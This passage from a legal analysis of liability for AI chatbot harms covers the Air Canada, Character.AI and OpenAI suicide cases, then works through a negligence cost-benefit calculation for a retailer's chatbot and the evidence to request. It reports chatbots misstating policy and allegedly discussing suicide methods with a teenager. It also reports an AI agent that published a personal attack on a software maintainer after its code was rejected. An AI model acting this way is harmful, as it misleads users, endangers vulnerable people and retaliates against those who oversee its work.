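In the cases discussed so far, the companies had built the AI they offered to the public, and the people suing them had not put the questions to it themselves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer brought a claim against the company whose website he had used. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

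Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments and held the airline liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving false information to someone entitled to rely on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded the customer, Moffatt, about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

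Although the loss was purely financial, the claim could succeed because Moffatt was the airline's customer. The same reasoning would apply if the repairs website's chatbot promised a customer a discount. It would not help Weber much, because he did not rely on anything the website told him.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada told the tribunal little about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show how much testing would have been enough. An airline that had checked the chatbot's answers about fares against its own policy before every update would have had a stronger defence. Linking to the right page was not an adequate substitute for checking the answers, and neither were the links in the Munich case.

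### Suits over suicide and self-harm

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence and product liability, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech at that stage.

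This distinction between design and ideas could matter a great deal to companies. A claimant who objects only to a cruel sentence has to answer free speech arguments and show why the model produced it, which is difficult. If the objection is to a missing age check, the claimant can point to a decision that people at the company made. The student insulted by the study-help chatbot would probably do better to challenge the lack of an output filter than the insult itself.

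But the ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so the judge did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury will decide whether Character.AI's safeguards were adequate.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in California in August 2025, raises the question more directly. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never stopped the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, arguing that he had broken the terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven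 more suits followed in November 2025, some over suicides and others over delusions and other psychological harm. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

Both sides' accounts of the precautions could be correct, since OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can fail in long conversations. If the filter did flag the messages, that would be good evidence that OpenAI could have recognised the danger, and the dispute would be about what a reasonable company does after such a warning. The terms of use are a weaker defence, since a company that offers a chatbot to the public can expect some distressed teenagers to ignore them. OpenAI could still contest causation, because the parents would have to show that ending the conversations or alerting someone would probably have prevented the death.

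### Which precautions counted

| Precaution | Legal claim and case | Did it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that answers may be wrong | Defamation, *Walters* | Yes, for a reader who knew the risk and disbelieved the answer |
| Warnings that answers may be wrong | Defamation, *Starbuck* | Undecided; the judge had no evidence of what users saw |
| Efforts to reduce errors | Defamation, *Walters* | Yes; the claimant did not rebut OpenAI's expert |
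| Efforts to reduce errors | Injunction to protect a company's reputation, Munich | No, because the claim does not require fault |
| Links to sources | Injunction to protect a company's reputation, Munich | No; the linked pages did not contain the central accusations |
| Links to sources | Trademark infringement, Berlin | Yes; they helped show that the content came from others |
| Link to the correct policy | Negligent misrepresentation, *Moffatt* | No; the customer could rely on the chatbot's answer |
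| Changing the answer after a complaint | Injunction to protect a company's reputation, Munich | No, without a binding promise not to repeat it |
| Acting on complaints | Defamation, *Starbuck* | Undecided; failure to act could help prove actual malice |
| Age checks | Negligence and product liability, *Garcia* | Undecided; the claims could proceed, but the parties settled |
| Referrals to crisis helplines | Negligence and product liability, *Raine* | No ruling by the end of 2025 |

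## Assessing one company's measures step by step

None of these courts calculated what a precaution would have cost or how much harm it would have prevented. The example of a retailer's chatbot shows how such a calculation works. The company and all its figures are invented.

### The basic calculation

The chatbot answers 1,000,000 questions a month about returns, refunds and warranties, and gets 3% of them wrong. Most of these 30,000 wrong answers do no harm, but one in 100 costs a customer $200, for instance because he returns a chair after the real deadline. The expected loss is 300 × $200, or $60,000 a month.

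The retailer could add a source check, a program that compares each answer with the written policy before the customer sees it. The check costs $10,000 a month to run and catches 60% of wrong answers. It also holds back 2% of the 970,000 correct ones, so 19,400 customers have to wait for an employee. At $0.50 each, that adds $9,700, bringing the monthly total to $19,700.

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) adapts Judge Hand's test to precautions that a company adds one at a time. The Sedona Conference is an American legal research institute. It wrote the test for data security, and courts don't have to follow it. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if:

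B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B and P mean the same as in Hand's test, and H is the size of the harm. The number 1 marks the company's existing measures, and 2 marks the same measures with the extra precaution. The source check adds a burden of $19,700 and reduces the expected loss by $36,000, from $60,000 to $24,000, so leaving it out looks negligent.

The retailer could also have another model review every answer that passes the source check. This would halve the remaining errors and avoid another $12,000 of loss, but it would cost $30,000, so the test doesn't require it.

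The retailer has to assess the two measures separately. Together they cost $49,700 and avoid $48,000 in harm, so a company that compared only these totals could wrongly conclude that it needed neither.

The Sedona Conference counts burdens and benefits for everyone affected, including the customers who wait. The retailer's own calculation differs because it pays for the check while its customers bear the whole $60,000 loss. If the retailer honoured every wrong answer, it would bear that loss itself and have a commercial reason to buy the check.

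The retailer can't easily exaggerate the burden of such checks either, because they are available ready-made. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes one that takes less than half a second and is meant to run on every answer.

### How sensitive is the result?

The table shows the monthly benefit of the source check minus its burden when two of the figures change.

| Wrong answers that cost a customer $200 | 1% of correct answers held back | 2% held back | 5% held back |
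|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | $3,150 | −$1,700 | −$16,250 |
| 1 in 100 | $21,150 | $16,300 | $1,750 |
| 1 in 50 | $57,150 | $52,300 | $37,750 |

The retailer can test the check to measure quite precisely what share of correct answers it holds back. It knows much less about how many wrong answers cost customers money, because many of those customers never complain. Suppose it contacts 500 customers who received wrong answers and finds that five of them lost $200. The true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.9%. The check is worth its cost only if the share is above roughly 0.55%, so the survey is too small to show whether it is. The retailer would have to contact about 2,000 customers to be reasonably confident.

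A company that presents a single result without a range probably claims more precision than it has. If the result depends on an uncertain figure, a court should ask what the company did to find out more about that figure.

### The same loss under different laws

The Sedona Conference counts only harm for which the law provides a remedy, so the benefit of the check depends on the legal claim.

In a claim for negligent misrepresentation, the full $36,000 could count, because the customers relied on the retailer's own answers, as Jake Moffatt relied on Air Canada's. The check's 60% success rate would also help a customer prove causation. Yao (2026) applies the same doctrine to people who follow an AI system's advice in *Acting with AI*, and notes that a California law, AB 316, stops companies from defending themselves just by saying the AI acted autonomously.

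The retailer's customers suffered a purely financial loss, which the EU's product liability directive would not cover, however cheap the check was. They would have to rely on national law instead. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### If the answer causes an injury

Suppose the retailer also sells medicines, and its chatbot gives 100,000 health answers a month. Again 3% are wrong, and one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to an injury that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $300,000 a month.

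The source check again costs $10,000 and holds back 2% of correct answers, which a pharmacist now has to handle at $5 each. The burden is therefore still $19,700, but the check avoids $180,000 of loss. The review by another model now avoids a further $60,000 of loss and costs $30,000, so the test requires both measures. It may be cheaper to stop the chatbot from recommending doses and refer those questions to the pharmacist.

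In an American negligence case, the injured customer would still have to show that the retailer owed a duty of care, which should be easier if the chatbot gave personal advice.

Because the EU directive imposes strict liability, the retailer could add both measures and still owe damages if a court found the chatbot defective. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update while it still controls the software. He reports that Austria's government had not sent its implementing bill to parliament by 4 December.

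The calculation is much less reliable here because injuries are rare. If one wrong answer in 30,000 caused an injury, the source check would avoid $60,000 in expected harm a month, three times its burden. Yet the retailer would have about a 30% chance of going a year without an injury, and might then conclude that the chatbot was safe.

The retailer should therefore count dangerous answers as well as injuries. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest in *Operational Agency* that a system's own risk logs can provide the probability and size of harm for Hand's test. They consider a developer that ignores such logs to be in a weaker position than the tugboat owners who had no radios, because the developer already has the warning.

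### If the chatbot accuses someone

Suppose independent traders also sell through the retailer's website, and about 20 times a month the chatbot falsely tells customers that some of these traders sell counterfeits. The customers lose nothing because they buy from someone else, so a retailer that counted only customers' losses would find no reason to act.

Nobody can say in advance how much harm such an accusation will do to a trader, and the Sedona Conference takes no position on how to value intangible harms such as emotional distress. But the retailer can work out how large the harm would have to be to justify a precaution. Suppose it holds back accusations against named traders unless its own records confirm them. If this costs $2,700 a month, including the cost of delaying true answers, and prevents 18 false accusations a month, the retailer spends $150 to prevent each one. A false accusation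 of selling counterfeits almost certainly does more than $150 of harm on average, so the retailer can justify the precaution without an exact figure.

This method works only when the precaution costs far less than any plausible value of the harm. It also ignores how unevenly the harm falls. One trader may lose her business so that thousands of customers can save a few seconds each, and an average doesn't show whether that is fair.

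A private trader suing for defamation in the United States could use the $150 figure as evidence of negligence. It would be less useful to a public figure, who has to prove actual malice, and irrelevant to a German court that followed the Munich ruling.

The harm also grows with the number of readers. Yao describes an AI agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had not reviewed the post. Having a person approve every private chatbot answer would be impractical, but having a person approve an agent's public posts about named people is a modest burden.

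### What evidence to ask for

A court, regulator or business customer can check a company's reasoning by asking for five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | A convincing answer | A superficial answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on real use | Error rates for the whole product on a sample of customers' questions, repeated after each significant change | The model developer's benchmark score |
| Alternatives considered | The cost and expected effect of each measure the company rejected | "No filter is perfect" |
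| Thresholds chosen | Missed errors and false refusals at several settings, and the reason for the choice | "We use the recommended setting" |
| Response to notices | Dates of each complaint, block, correction and retest | An email address and a template reply |
| Records kept | The question, answer, retrieved documents, model version and filter result | A written policy on keeping logs |

**Tests.** Mukherjee and Chang consider it strong evidence of carelessness if a company doesn't look for ways around its system's safeguards. A good benchmark score doesn't make up for skipping this search.

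**Alternatives.** Companies can enforce some rules exactly, though no filter is perfect for every rule. For example, a program can fill in the number of days for returns from the retailer's policy database, so that the model never has to produce it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a filter for a model that can write any text can block every forbidden answer and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which answers break the rule. For some rules, no such algorithm exists. The proof doesn't show how often filters fail in practice.

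Competitors' practices matter too. Under the Sedona Conference's proposal, a company that omits a customary precaution has to justify the omission. It could show that its own method works at least as well, or that the precaution would cost more than it is worth. Evidence that the company followed custom carries less weight, as it did for the tugboat owners.

**Thresholds.** AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of blocking any answer that scores below 0.7 for agreement with the source. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a medical answer with four claims, three of which the source supports. The answer scores 0.75, so it would pass at a threshold of 0.7, but at their example threshold of 0.85 it goes to a person for review. They treat the choice of threshold as a question of accountability and want companies to record their reasons for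 it.

The retailer can justify its threshold with the same calculation. Suppose a stricter setting would catch 75% of wrong answers instead of 60%, but hold back 5% of correct ones instead of 2%. This setting would prevent another $9,000 in losses but cost an extra $14,550, so the retailer has a good reason not to use it for questions about returns. The retailer would need a separate calculation for health advice.

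**Notices.** The retailer should be able to show how it handled an actual complaint, preferably from a trader who had never used the chatbot. A quick reply proves little unless someone tested whether the chatbot had stopped making the accusation.

**Records.** Yao treats the log of the interaction as the main evidence of what went wrong. Asking the chatbot afterwards why it gave an answer is a poor substitute, because its explanation may not match how it produced the answer.

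### Audits, standards and insurance

The closest ready-made checklist is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, lists all the standard's requirements. The standard requires companies to test their systems before release, keep logs where permitted, and have outside experts test for hallucinations and harmful output at least every three months. Companies must also have a plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss, a situation close to the retailer's. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, the test report must cover the risks tested, the method, the findings and the deadlines for fixing problems.

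The standard has some gaps. Companies must filter users' messages, but recording why they chose the filter's thresholds is optional. The standard doesn't expressly require a company to compare the costs and benefits of the measures it rejected, or to accept complaints from people who don't use the product. A certified retailer could therefore still be unable to answer the trader it had accused.

The certificate's independence is also questionable. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the one before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit rating agencies took payment from the companies they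 rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because they lose money if a certified agent causes insured losses.

Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest, warns that certificates should not replace an institution's own judgement. It recommends a new assessment after events such as a change of model, new instructions or a serious incident.

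Certification under the international standard ISO 42001 covers how a company manages AI, but not how a particular chatbot behaves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for systemic risks within a model provider. The checklist separates owning a risk, overseeing it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The retailer doesn't have to follow the checklist, but could use the same division so that whoever runs the chatbot isn't the only person checking it.

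Insurers can require precautions too. AIUC's co-founder Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers track what goes wrong and can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. AINews reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, introduced insurance for its voice agents, conditional on AIUC-1 certification and more than 5,000 simulated attacks. The attacks test safety, security, reliability and privacy, so they don't show how often an agent gets a refund policy wrong.

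A low insurance premium is also weak evidence of care, because liability insurers base premiums on what a company is likely to have to pay, which can be much less than the harm it causes. If few of the retailer's customers would sue over $200, most of their $60,000 monthly loss would not affect the premium.
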